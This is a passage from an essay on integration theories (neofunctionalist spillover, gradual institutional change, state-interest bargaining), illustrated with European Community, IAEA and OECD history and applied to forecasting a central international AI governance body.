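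The evidence on interest groups is mixed. Haas found firms and unions organizing at the European level during the 1950s. But in 1959 William Diebold found little sign that the Community had changed the pattern of production or trade, which suggests that producers had little reason to shift their attention to it. EUROFER, an association of steelmakers with real influence over production quotas, dates only from 1976.

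Jean Monnet, the first president of the High Authority and the Community's best-known official, wanted instead to keep integrating one sector at a time, with nuclear energy and transport next. According to Moravcsik, Monnet was so hostile to the plan for a customs union that in 1955 and 1956 he begged Paul-Henri Spaak of Belgium, Johan Willem Beyen of the Netherlands and the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, to drop it.

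Euratom therefore fits the theory better than the Economic Community does. Haas saw it as an extension of cooperation on coal, since nuclear power was expected to reduce Europe's dependence on imported oil. Alter and Steinberg write that governments refused an atomic energy union, but this is wrong as stated, because the six signed the Euratom treaty in 1957. Nuclear integration achieved little, however, and within a few years the customs union that Monnet had opposed was clearly the more important project.

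Moravcsik attributes the customs union to a change in world trade. After the war, industrial countries increasingly sold manufactured goods to one another, and most of this shift had happened well before the Community finished cutting its tariffs. Haas himself acknowledged that governments' positions at the Messina conference of 1955, where the plans took shape, matched their economic interests.

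The six also gave the new institutions less power over governments. The High Authority could withhold payments from a state that broke the rules, but under the Treaty of Rome the Commission could only take the state to court and obtain a declaration that it was in breach. If officials and interest groups had been winning governments over to common authority, one would expect the new institutions to have more power than the High Authority had.

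Some things did carry over from the first treaty to the second. Negotiators used the coal and steel treaty as a template, and the Article 177 procedure for questions from national courts came from it. The earlier version covered only the validity of the Community's acts, and the negotiators of 1957 extended it to questions of interpretation. Alter and Steinberg also suggest that the High Authority's weakness reassured governments by showing that their ministers could control a common executive. If so, the first Community helped bring about the second, but for a reason unrelated to spillover.

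A coal crisis soon tested the theory again. In 1959, with too much coal on the market and prices falling, the High Authority asked governments to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have allowed it to impose production quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help. France, West Germany and Italy refused, preferring to deal with the crisis themselves.

Governments did agree to such a declaration for steel in 1981, after five years in which national measures had proved expensive and ineffective. According to Alter and Steinberg, they agreed partly because the treaty would expire in 2002, so the Commission could not keep the powers indefinitely. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, firms in several countries asked for another declaration. Governments declined, and the treaty expired on schedule.

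### What governments can do instead

Schmitter revised the theory around 1970, using research on two attempts at integration in Latin America that both later failed. The revised version distinguishes an institution's scope (the range of issues it covers) from its level (how much authority it has over them). Either can rise or fall without the other. The table applies the possible outcomes to an imaginary body that compares the results of national AI safety tests. The table's definitions of retrenchment and muddle-about follow Stumpf's *The further development of Neofunctionalism*.

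| Outcome | Scope | Level | How it might look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Higher | The body takes on model security as well, and can demand access to models |
| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged | Governments create separate forums for security and for accidents, and keep control of each |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Higher | The body still deals only with tests, but its findings bind members |
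| Retrenchment | Narrower | Higher | Members drop every subject except biological risks, but decide on those together |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Lower | Staff may discuss any AI risk, but lose the right to request data |
| Spill-back | Narrower | Lower | Members stop sharing most results and ignore the body's advice on the rest |
| Encapsulation | Unchanged | Unchanged | The body goes on comparing test results for decades |

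Encapsulation is the normal outcome. Schmitter thinks hundreds if not thousands of organizations are encapsulated, each providing a service to satisfied clients and changing little else.

Members reconsider their commitment when the organization disappoints them or outside events put it under strain. Schmitter calls each round of reconsideration a decision cycle. In the early cycles, members distrust one another and have invested little, so spillover is unlikely and one country's defection can end the scheme. Spill-around is tempting because many uncontroversial subjects are available for new forums.

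Spillover becomes the most likely outcome only in what Schmitter calls the priming cycles, when common rules and cross-border groups have begun to influence what governments want. It is more likely if those groups are strong, if the organisation's staff propose measures before anyone asks for them, and if membership brings international status. In 2002 Schmitter counted as many as five such cycles in the EU's history, none of which had ended in encapsulation.

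Members who think they are getting a fair share of the benefits have no reason to change anything, so a smoothly running organization tends to stay as it is. Moderately dissatisfied members may ask for new tasks that would benefit them, or for a central authority that can redistribute the gains. Very dissatisfied members cut back their commitments or leave.

### The boycott of 1965–66 and Haas's retreat

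For a few years events fit the original theory. The Economic Community completed its customs union ahead of schedule and agreed on a common farm policy, which France badly wanted. In 1965 the Commission, under Walter Hallstein, tried to use the farm policy as leverage for wider changes. It offered permanent funding for agriculture in a package that would also have given the Community its own revenue from tariffs and farm levies and given the European Parliament more say over the budget.

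This was a nearly pure case of cultivated spillover, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president, rejected it. He also objected to the wider use of majority voting, due to begin in January 1966. French ministers stayed away from Community meetings for about seven months. They returned under the Luxembourg compromise, in which governments agreed to seek unanimity whenever a member's very important interests were at stake. France added that in such cases discussion must continue until everyone agreed. In practice, this preserved a national veto into the 1980s.

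Stanley Hoffmann, a critic of the theory, had argued in 1964 that neofunctionalists underrated nationalism and governments' attachment to sovereignty. Later neofunctionalists replied that the boycott did not stop the Community's tasks and authority from growing in the longer run. That is true, but Haas's prediction had a deadline, so later growth does not make it correct.

Haas made concessions as early as 1968, in a new preface that allowed for the "dramatic political actor", a leader like de Gaulle who does not follow the logic of small economic gains. Haas also admitted having neglected the world outside Europe. When growth slowed in the 1970s, governments became more defensive and less willing to look for common solutions. Haas's next book on the subject, in 1975, was *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Haas now thought it better to study regional integration as one part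 of the wider interdependence between states.

### The European Court and the theory's revival

Interest in the theory revived in the mid-1980s with the plan for a single market, but its best evidence came from the Court of Justice. Burley and Mattli (1993) argued in *Europe Before the Court* that the Court had quietly turned the Treaty of Rome into something like a constitution, and that neofunctionalism could explain how it did so.

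The landmark 1963 ruling shows the mechanism. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport firm, objected to the customs duty on a chemical it had imported from West Germany. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether a private firm could rely on the treaty, and the Court said it could. The firm wanted its money back and did not need to care about European unity. But the ruling gave other firms a reason to sue, and each new case made European law more useful to the next firm.

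Governments found this hard to stop because the rulings took the form of technical legal reasoning, and reversing the Court's reading of the treaty required all members to agree on an amendment. Geoffrey Garrett had argued instead in 1992 that the Court generally ruled in line with the interests of powerful members such as France and Germany because they would otherwise have curbed it. Stone Sweet (2010) observes in *The European Court of Justice and the judicialization of EU governance* that neither side had tested its argument systematically. Burley and Mattli relied on case law and existing studies, and Garrett on selected examples.

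Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz turned the idea into a broader theory. In their account, companies that trade across borders would rather deal with one set of rules than fifteen, so they demand common rules, and EU institutions supply them. Companies and others then test the limits of those rules in court, and the rulings make the rules more precise and move them further from what governments intended. Integration should therefore advance fastest in the sectors with the most cross-border business.

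To test this kind of feedback, Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell collected data on trade between members, references from national courts to the Court of Justice, and European legislation over the life of the Community. In a 1998 statistical analysis, they found that trade and litigation had become causally connected. Rulings that removed national barriers to trade also pressed governments to adopt common regulations. Once the single market was complete, litigation depended less on trade and more on the growing body of EU rules. In 2002 Neil Fligstein and Stone Sweet extended the analysis to lobbying and again found a self-reinforcing system, although not all the activities they measured affected one another.

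The effect of trade on litigation is weak evidence for spillover, because trade might have grown without the Community. Later, EU rules replaced trade as the source of lawsuits, which is much better evidence because those rules came from earlier integration. This feedback can also die out. Alter and Steinberg report that the Court heard an average of 31 coal and steel cases a year from 1958 to 1963, but only 5.5 a year from 1964 to 1969, perhaps because the High Authority was no longer making many decisions worth contesting.

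Moravcsik accepts that neofunctionalist claims about the Court have held up, but he considers the case rare because it depended on independent national courts with a reason to apply European law, many litigants with money at stake, and governments that could not respond quickly. Schmitter, surprisingly, is less willing to count the Court as evidence for the theory. He attributes the Court's influence to a legal profession with shared doctrines and respect for the rule of law, which is a different kind of interdependence from the economic kind Haas had in mind.

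### Can the revised theory be proved wrong?

Haas's original version of neofunctionalism made a clear prediction that proved wrong. The revised version has a term for every outcome, including collapse, and Moravcsik calls the framework essentially unfalsifiable. He complains that Haas counted the European Economic Community as a success for the theory even though its institutions were less centralized than those of the European Coal and Steel Community.

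Schmitter specifies what would count against the theory. One such result would be an organization whose role changed without an earlier rise in tension. Another would be serious tension that led members neither to compensate one another nor to look for alternatives. The theory is false if, after several decision cycles, the conditions Schmitter lists have no effect on what governments do, or have the opposite of the predicted effect.

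In practice these tests are loose. Schmitter expects moderate dissatisfaction to lead to spillover and severe dissatisfaction to lead to withdrawal, but does not define the boundary between them. A scholar who sets that boundary after seeing the result can explain either outcome. Schmitter also concedes that the model predicts the start of integration and the first decision cycle very poorly.

More specific claims can be tested, and some have failed. Neofunctionalists expected integration to become controversial, and the controversy to draw in more people and strengthen the common institutions. Hooghe and Marks found that by 2005 European integration had led to 28 national referendums in 17 member and candidate countries, and that the permissive consensus had become a "constraining dissensus". More people had become involved, as the theory predicted, but many of them wanted less integration.

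The theory is therefore most useful for working out how a particular arrangement might grow. Before governments act, anyone using it to make a forecast would have to name the dissatisfied members, the missing task and the groups likely to demand it.

### Predictions for a central AI body

On the spillover view, a central AI body would begin as a much narrower arrangement, but most narrow arrangements would never develop that far. A scheme for reporting AI accidents, like the one that signatories of the November 2026 Paris declaration considered exploring, would probably become useful and routine without growing into a central body.

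Joint safety testing has more potential to expand. Several governments might agree to accept one another's test results so that developers need not repeat the tests in each country. The results would be unreliable if a developer could give each institute a different version of its model, so governments would need common rules on access. They would also need common rules on security, because a thief who copied a model could remove the safeguards that the institutes had tested. The pressure for these rules would be strong if governments depended on the results to decide which models to allow, but weak if each government could easily repeat the tests itself.

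Developers would support wider powers if they found one international rulebook cheaper to follow than several national ones. The scheme's staff would propose combining access rules with something reluctant governments wanted. The clearest sign of spillover would be governments and companies citing the testing scheme's failures, rather than an accident or a rival's progress, as their reason for giving it more authority.

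The theory doesn't predict when a central body would emerge, but it implies several rounds of disputes and repairs, probably over many years, with little chance of a large transfer of authority in the first. Even if cooperation kept widening, governments might create separate organizations for testing, accidents and computer chips instead of one central body. Early neofunctionalists assumed that each new task would go to the same institution, and Schmitter acknowledges that this was a mistake even in Europe.

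As the body grew, it would also attract opposition. Few voters would notice a committee that compared test methods until it could delay a product they used or restrict a company that employed them. If Europe is a guide, the body would meet its strongest public resistance after it had become important.

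## The gradual-change view: layering, conversion and drift

Britain's Labour Party set out in 1900 to abolish the House of Lords, where landowners sat by right of birth. It never did, despite governing several times. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, the Conservatives added members appointed for life in 1958, and Labour removed most of the hereditary members in 1999. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen use this history in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* to argue that small revisions can add up to a transformation.

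The gradual-change view grew out of dissatisfaction with the idea of critical junctures, though both belong to historical institutionalism. If early choices lock an institution in, large changes have to come from outside and in bursts. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2005 book on rich democracies, Streeck and Thelen complained that this reasoning led scholars to understate the changes under way, or to treat them as minor adjustments that kept existing systems going.

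Mahoney and Thelen start from the fact that institutions benefit some people more than others. The losers keep looking for ways to change the rules, so the winners have to keep defending them. Rules also need interpreting and enforcing, often by people who did not write them. The US Congress deliberately made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak when it created it in 1964. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the judges' broad readings of the law produced one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

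### Four kinds of change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change:

- Displacement: new rules replace old ones. This can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when people in China moved from state-run to market institutions.
- Layering: new rules join existing ones. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, but they added voluntary private ones, which they hoped would become more important over time.
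- Conversion: existing rules serve new purposes. The YMCA, for example, turned from a mainly religious mission into a community organization.
- Drift: a rule that nobody updates comes to have a different effect. As Japanese voters moved to the cities, the ruling party left the electoral districts alone, which gave rural votes more weight.

Drift is sometimes deliberate. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, gives the example of a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans. The clause later hindered states' attempts to extend health coverage, and employers only had to stop Congress from amending it.

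### Predicting which kind will occur

Mahoney and Thelen predict how an institution will change based on whether defenders of the existing rules can block change and how much discretion people have in applying those rules. They adapted the scheme from Hacker, but their predictions differ from his for all four combinations of these conditions.

| Power to block change | Discretion in applying the rules | Mahoney and Thelen expect | Hacker expects |
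|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little | Layering | Drift |
| Strong | Wide | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak | Little | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak | Wide | Conversion | Formal revision or repeal |

Mahoney and Thelen argue that powerful defenders can stop others from repealing or reinterpreting a rule, but often cannot stop them from adding to it. They expect drift where officials have wide discretion, because officials can then neglect a rule without breaking it. Some American presidents, for instance, have enforced workplace safety laws vigorously, while others have hardly enforced the same laws at all. Hacker, by contrast, was thinking of drift in precise rules, such as benefit formulas. Officials cannot adapt such a rule without an amendment, so it goes out of date if opponents can block amendments.

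If an AI treaty set an exact threshold for dangerous models and gave the United States and China a veto over changes, Mahoney and Thelen would expect governments to add new rules around the threshold, while Hacker would expect the threshold to become obsolete. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) finds drift most likely where there are many opportunities to block change and weak provisions for updating rules automatically, which founders can strengthen.

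### Layering: the IAEA's Additional Protocol

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. Routine inspections had covered only agreed points in the facilities Iraq had declared.

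*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, calls American leadership essential to the reform that followed and also credits the IAEA's director general and staff. At the end of 1993 the agency began a programme that separated what it could do under existing agreements, such as using satellite images, from what needed new legal authority. A committee of member states negotiated the new powers from July 1996 to April 1997, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved them in May as the Model Additional Protocol.

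The protocol is a clear case of layering, because a state adds it to its safeguards agreement, which remains in force. The state must then report on its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, and can seek access elsewhere if they have questions or find inconsistencies. Supporters compromised to get this agreed. The IAEA had once proposed that states report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports, but the protocol requires reports only on exports, without systematic verification.

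Each state also decides for itself whether to adopt the Additional Protocol. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, while 47 had only a safeguards agreement. The states without a protocol have included some of those with the most to inspect. In March 2009, Rosenthal and colleagues counted six treaty members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico.

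Lawyers disagree over how much of this authority was new. Some argue that the old agreements already entitled the IAEA to look for undeclared material. If so, the agency partly converted its existing rules before adding new ones. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) disputes this reading. The older powers were not enough in practice, since North Korea refused when the IAEA used them in 1993 to demand access to two sites.

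The case is not purely gradual either, since the reform began with the shock of Iraq. Hogan (2019), in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, observes that most crises lead to continuity or incremental change. The shock explains why governments acted in the 1990s, but after six years they produced an optional addition to an existing system.

### Conversion: from Marshall aid to the OECD

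In 1948 Western European governments founded the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) to coordinate American aid under the Marshall Plan. The aid ended within about four years, but the organization kept working to reduce trade barriers and ease payments between its members. By 1959 it needed a new purpose, because Western Europe's main currencies had become convertible and the members had split into two trading blocs after failing to agree on a free-trade area.

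Under Secretary of State Douglas Dillon led a United States push to give the OEEC a new role. The United States wanted to limit the damage from the trade split and to get Europeans to pay more of the cost of aid to poor countries. In December 1960 the OEEC's eighteen members, the United States and Canada signed a convention that turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The change took effect in September 1961, and the OECD kept the OEEC's legal personality and Paris headquarters.

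The OECD gained members and took on more policy areas but gained little authority. Its decisions can bind members, but only by mutual agreement, and a member that abstains is not bound. The OECD did not keep the OEEC's code for removing trade restrictions, partly because the US Congress guarded its control over American trade policy.

The change of 1961 was partly displacement, because governments wrote a new convention. The organization's later history is a purer example of conversion. The convention's aims, such as economic growth and expanding trade, are so broad that members did not have to rewrite them when they developed international tax rules, compared schoolchildren's test results and adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019.

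### Drift: the IAEA's small quantities protocol

In the 1970s the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol, which suspended most reporting duties and inspections for countries with little or no nuclear material. This made sense while safeguards mainly meant checking declared material, because these countries had almost nothing to check. After Iraq, the IAEA was also expected to look for undeclared material, but the same text prevented it from doing so. Nobody had to push for this change in the protocol's effect, which reduced the agency's power.

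The Board decided in 2005 that the original text was a weakness and approved a stricter one, but each country had to agree to the change. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, five countries agreed in 2024, and 15 still had the original version. The IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions about those 15. Drift can therefore continue for decades after an organization has recognized it and approved a remedy.

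### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest AI has to such an evolving body is a network of government testing institutes. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement governments had made in Seoul that May. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the institutes as "technical organisations". They would work together on research, testing and guidance, but the network had no authority over developers or governments.

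In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a "re-focus" and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out that the new name omitted "safety". Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names that year. The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

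The Paris declaration of November 2026 brought the network a little closer to a formal role. Its signatories, in the text on Government.nl, "recognize the role" that existing networks, including this one, "can play" in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible. This endorses the network more than it assigns it a task, and gives it no money or right to demand results. Of the ten founding members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed. The signatories also promise a public repository of evaluation findings, but do not say who will run it. If the network ran it, that would be a small case of layering.

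Neither version of the scheme applies well here. The network has no treaty, so its members could change its name and focus after one meeting, without reinterpreting or working around old rules. This flexibility would make it easy to give the network new tasks and equally easy to take them away.

### How thresholds and voluntary codes can drift

Rules for AI are especially prone to drift because the technology changes quickly. Suppose a treaty covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, developers could use about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model as capable as one that originally needed 10²⁶, and the treaty would not cover it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, but the Commission can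 change the number without new legislation, which reduces the danger of drift if it uses that power.

A capability threshold avoids this problem but can become less useful as more models cross it. Suppose governments agreed to meet whenever a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The first such meeting might be an emergency. If every leading model had that ability two years later, meetings would become routine, and governments could no longer use the threshold to identify which models needed urgent attention.

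Voluntary codes can drift even if companies keep every promise. A company might promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. If it later began using new models in its own research for six months before release, it could run an untested model for all six months without breaking its promise. The code would need new wording to cover internal use, and companies that benefited from the gap would have a reason to resist the change.

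Galvin and Hacker studied how people respond to drift in four areas of American social and labour policy. People who lose from drift organize and demand change, but because the old rule remains in force, they often have to settle for second-best solutions elsewhere. If a threshold in an AI treaty went out of date and one government vetoed any revision, others might start a separate testing scheme or tighten their national laws. This would give them some protection but leave authority over AI more scattered.

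### More authority, or only more tasks?

An organization can take on many tasks without having the power to compel anyone. The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA real authority over the states that joined, while the OECD mostly gained subjects to work on. So far, AI governance looks more like the OECD. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) found that governments had added AI to the agendas of existing organizations and created new forums for it, but had kept control over negotiating and implementing their commitments, which were mostly non-binding.

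The difference probably arises because the IAEA already had inspectors and binding agreements, so a new layer could extend obligations that states had accepted. The AI network has no such obligations. Even if its members added a repository, a joint testing exercise and an annual report, a developer could still refuse to give them access to a model. These cases suggest that layering is better at strengthening existing authority than at creating it, though two international cases cannot establish a general rule.

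Layering is also easy to confuse with spillover. Layering describes what happens to the rules and spillover explains why, so one event can be both. The IAEA could not reliably detect diversion without looking beyond declared sites, which is the kind of link between tasks that neofunctionalists look for. Yet states had tolerated that gap for about twenty years before Iraq exposed it. The creation of the OECD owed more to American aims and the trade split than to any problem left over from distributing aid, so it was not spillover. It would not be spillover either if the AI network took on the repository of findings simply because it was the most convenient body available.

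The gradual-change view is hard to prove wrong because almost any change short of an upheaval fits one of its four categories. The scheme for predicting which kind of change will occur is meant to solve this, but its two versions give conflicting predictions. The view is better at describing how institutions change than at predicting when one will become powerful.

### Predictions for a central AI body

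On this view, a central AI body would probably have no obvious founding date. States would add powers to an organization that already had some binding rules, or reinterpret the mandate of one with broad aims. New obligations would probably be optional at first, which would create two classes of members, and the countries with the most to inspect might be among the last to accept them. If the United States and China could block changes, they would be more likely to allow new rules than to let others replace the original ones. A body that originally made decisions by consensus might therefore still do so after it gained inspectors.

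The process would also be slow. The Additional Protocol took six years from the discovery in Iraq to the Board's approval, and 27 years later a quarter of the states without nuclear weapons still had only the older agreement in force. An AI body that moved at that pace would need rules that could be updated without a new treaty. Otherwise, its rules would be out of date before most countries had joined.

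The clearest sign that layering was producing authority would be a country with a leading AI developer accepting inspections it could not refuse case by case. The gradual-change view would be wrong about AI if ten years of new tasks brought no such obligation, or if governments founded a strong new organization outright.

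## The state-interest view: governments decide, whatever the path

The European Union went through two severe crises in the 2010s. First, Greece and several other countries that used the euro came close to bankruptcy, and then asylum applications doubled to about 1.3 million a year in 2015 and 2016. Both crises exposed gaps in earlier integration. Members shared a currency without a common fund to help a country in trouble, and they had opened their internal borders without a workable way to share responsibility for refugees. Governments answered the euro crisis with a permanent rescue fund and joint supervision of banks, but in the migration crisis they failed to carry out their own legally binding plan to relocate 160,000 refugees.

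Intergovernmentalists explain the difference by what the reluctant governments stood to lose. As *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) describes it, the collapse of the euro would have hurt the richer northern countries too, so they had to agree to something, though they could largely set the terms. Countries that few refugees reached lost little by refusing, whatever the others did. Someone who looked only for shocks, or only for problems left over from earlier cooperation, would have expected similar results from both crises.

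Proponents of the state-interest view conclude from such comparisons that crises and earlier cooperation matter only by changing what powerful governments want, or what they would lose without a deal. The Coal and Steel Community fits this view too. Governments refused to hand over emergency powers for coal, but handed them over for steel two decades later, once acting alone had proved expensive.

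### Hoffmann and high politics

Stanley Hoffmann's *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), published just after France's boycott of the Community, is the classic statement of this view. Hoffmann separated economic welfare from "high politics", such as diplomacy and defence. A government may accept a loss on tariffs today because it expects to gain overall. But Hoffmann argued that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a loss on a vital issue, so governments would rather rely on themselves on such issues, even if the result is uncertain.

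If that is right, a secretariat can achieve only so much by combining proposals. A government might accept a loss of three points on inspections in return for a gain of five on accident reports, but not if the loss affects its security. Neofunctionalists expected integration to consume sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that even an artichoke has a heart, and that governments would become more watchful as the leaves came off.

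The six members also disagreed about what a united Europe was for. They could put that question off while cutting tariffs, but not when deciding on defence or whether to admit Britain. Hoffmann expected small countries to be the most satisfied with common institutions, since they had fewer high-politics interests to protect and little chance of getting their way in ordinary diplomacy. The September 2026 call for a central AI body, whose signatories include Norway, Kenya and Singapore, fits this pattern.

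Hoffmann also predicted that halfway schemes like the Community "must either snowball or roll back". Sixty years later, the European Union has done neither. Most of its members share a currency, which is close to the core of high politics, while their armies remain national. The line between high and low politics is evidently less fixed than Hoffmann thought. Schmitter suggests that low politics could gradually encroach on high politics without anyone paying much attention.

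AI is both a commercial product and a military technology. If governments came to see frontier models mainly as weapons, Hoffmann's argument implies that they would refuse to share control, however well a joint testing scheme had worked. Nuclear inspections are a partial counterexample. Most states have accepted them, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to do so.

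### Moravcsik's three steps

Andrew Moravcsik's version, liberal intergovernmentalism, relies less on the distinction between high and low politics. It assumes that governments cooperate mainly for economic reasons and respond to groups in their own societies. Moravcsik tested it on five major European bargains in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) and restated it in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (2018).

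In the first step, governments form national preferences. Firms, farmers and other groups press their government on each issue, and the government weighs their demands against its budget and other goals. In the early 1960s, for example, France could not afford to keep subsidizing its growing farm surpluses alone. According to Moravcsik, de Gaulle accepted a common farm policy to gain a protected market in Germany. To do so, he overrode hesitant farm groups, which preferred national subsidies, and set aside his own dislike of supranational institutions.

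Governments then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the best terms. Moravcsik thinks they can usually reach a deal without help from international officials.

The third step is choosing institutions, which depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Countries that adopt a common plug or data format have little reason to depart from it, so a forum may be enough. If each country would gain by secretly breaking an agreement while the others kept it, they need monitoring and enforcement to make their promises credible. Moravcsik points out that this could, surprisingly, lead governments to delegate most in sensitive areas such as farming and money, where both the gains from cooperation and the temptation to cheat are large.

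For AI, this would favour a body with strong powers to detect secret training of dangerous models and little authority over ordinary products. But Moravcsik now thinks the 1998 book exaggerated the need for supranational institutions. European governments have often relied on committees of national officials, informal rules or domestic law instead. The United States and China could likewise agree to inspect each other without founding a central body.

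### How a good alternative improves the terms

Suppose two countries are negotiating over how closely foreign inspectors may examine their AI developers, on a scale from 0 (companies report on themselves) to 10 (inspectors have full access). The first country has the leading developers and wants 0, while the second wants 10. An agreement at level *s* is worth 10 − *s* points to the first and *s* points to the second. If the talks fail, the first can still manage most of the risks alone, which is worth 6 points to it, but the second gets nothing.

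The first country will reject any level above 4, because it would then get less than 6 points. Moravcsik uses the standard Nash bargaining model, in which the parties settle where the product of their gains from the deal is largest. Here the product is (4 − *s*) × *s*, which is largest when *s* is 2. Both countries end up 2 points better off than without a deal, but the terms are much closer to what the first one wanted. The table shows how the result changes with the alternatives.

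| Situation | First country without a deal | Second country without a deal | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| An accident makes acting alone worse for both | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| An accident makes acting alone worse for the first only | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both do well alone | 8 | 3 | No deal |

An accident that hurts both countries equally makes a deal more valuable but doesn't change its terms. The terms change if the first country loses its good alternative to a deal. In the last row, the first country would accept at most 2 and the second at least 3, so no level suits both. If an accident made acting alone 3 points worse for each of them, they could agree on 2.5. This might look like a founding moment, even though neither government had changed which inspections it preferred.

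The model assumes that each side knows what the other would lose, but governments have reason to exaggerate how well they could manage alone. According to Moravcsik, the presidency of the EU Council checks whether a reluctant government's difficulties are genuine. The United States and China would have no third party to do this, and neither knows how dangerous the next generation of AI models will be.

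### Did governments intend the results?

Moravcsik argues that governments foresaw most of the consequences of their agreements that neofunctionalists describe as unintended. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, for example, had argued that governments were trapped in a farm policy whose surpluses and high costs they never intended. Moravcsik found that the governments had expected both, and had rejected expert advice to set lower subsidies because doing so would have been unpopular, especially in Germany.

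Governments sometimes made an agreement in order to produce its later effects. De Gaulle, for instance, wanted European integration to modernize French industry. Moravcsik also argues that governments' relative positions changed little over four decades. Germany and Britain favoured freer trade in industrial goods, while France was more sceptical and wanted subsidized markets for its surplus food. If earlier integration had been reshaping national interests, we would expect these positions to have changed more.

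In reply, neofunctionalists argue that preferences change. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, point out that companies invest on the basis of common rules and so gain an interest in keeping and extending them. A government that faithfully represents its companies will then want more integration than before. Earlier integration can also make having no deal worse for a government. For example, it may accept a law it dislikes because it expects the European Court to impose something similar anyway.

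Their most striking example concerns equal treatment of women. France and Britain had vetoed proposed laws on matters such as pregnancy and occupational pensions. The Court then put the core of these proposals into law by interpreting the treaty and a 1976 law that governments had already passed. It is hard to argue that France and Britain intended a result they had tried to block.

The evidence on monetary union is less clear. Sandholtz (1993) argues in *Choosing union* that talks became possible only after several governments came to favour strict control of inflation in the 1980s. That contradicts Moravcsik's view that governments' preferences are stable, but it does not prove that earlier integration caused the change.

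The euro is the hardest case for Moravcsik, who concedes that almost no member would join if it could choose again, yet none leaves. Governments focused too much on short-term benefits and now stay because leaving would cost too much. Moravcsik calls this an exception, though it is a very large one, and proposes using liberal intergovernmentalism to explain each decision and historical institutionalism to explain how past decisions limited the options. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the path does not matter.

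The state-interest view also risks circular reasoning, because anyone can look at an agreement and conclude that governments must have wanted it. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive?*, accuse Moravcsik of reading the sources in *The Choice for Europe* selectively to play up economic motives, above all farm interests. The account of de Gaulle's farm policy above depends on that disputed reading. Hooghe and Marks have a rival theory to defend, and admit that such debates are best left to people who did not invent the theories. Even so, a forecast based on state interests is worth little unless the forecaster specifies those interests before governments act.

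### When the public gets involved

They set out their rival theory, postfunctionalism, in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009). In this theory, countries can gain by governing some things together, but many people want their own national community to rule itself. The outcome depends partly on where the decision is made. Officials and lobbyists can often settle an issue quietly on its economic merits. But if it enters elections or referendums, parties can turn it into a question of national identity, which leaves governments less room to compromise.

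Hooghe and Marks argue that identity matters most when an issue's economic effects are unclear, its effects on the community are obvious, and mass organizations such as parties debate it in public. They count 22 referendums on European reform over 25 years, and governments lost 11 of them.

Moravcsik replies that voters change policy only when they have concrete demands on an issue that can decide general elections, such as migration, and that politicians respond to vaguer discontent with symbolic gestures. After Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, 80 per cent of "no" voters gave a main reason that was factually wrong or unrelated to Europe, or could give no reason. A second referendum reversed the result. Hodson and Puetter (2019) likewise observe that integration has intensified since Maastricht, and argue that mainstream governing parties found ways around public opposition.

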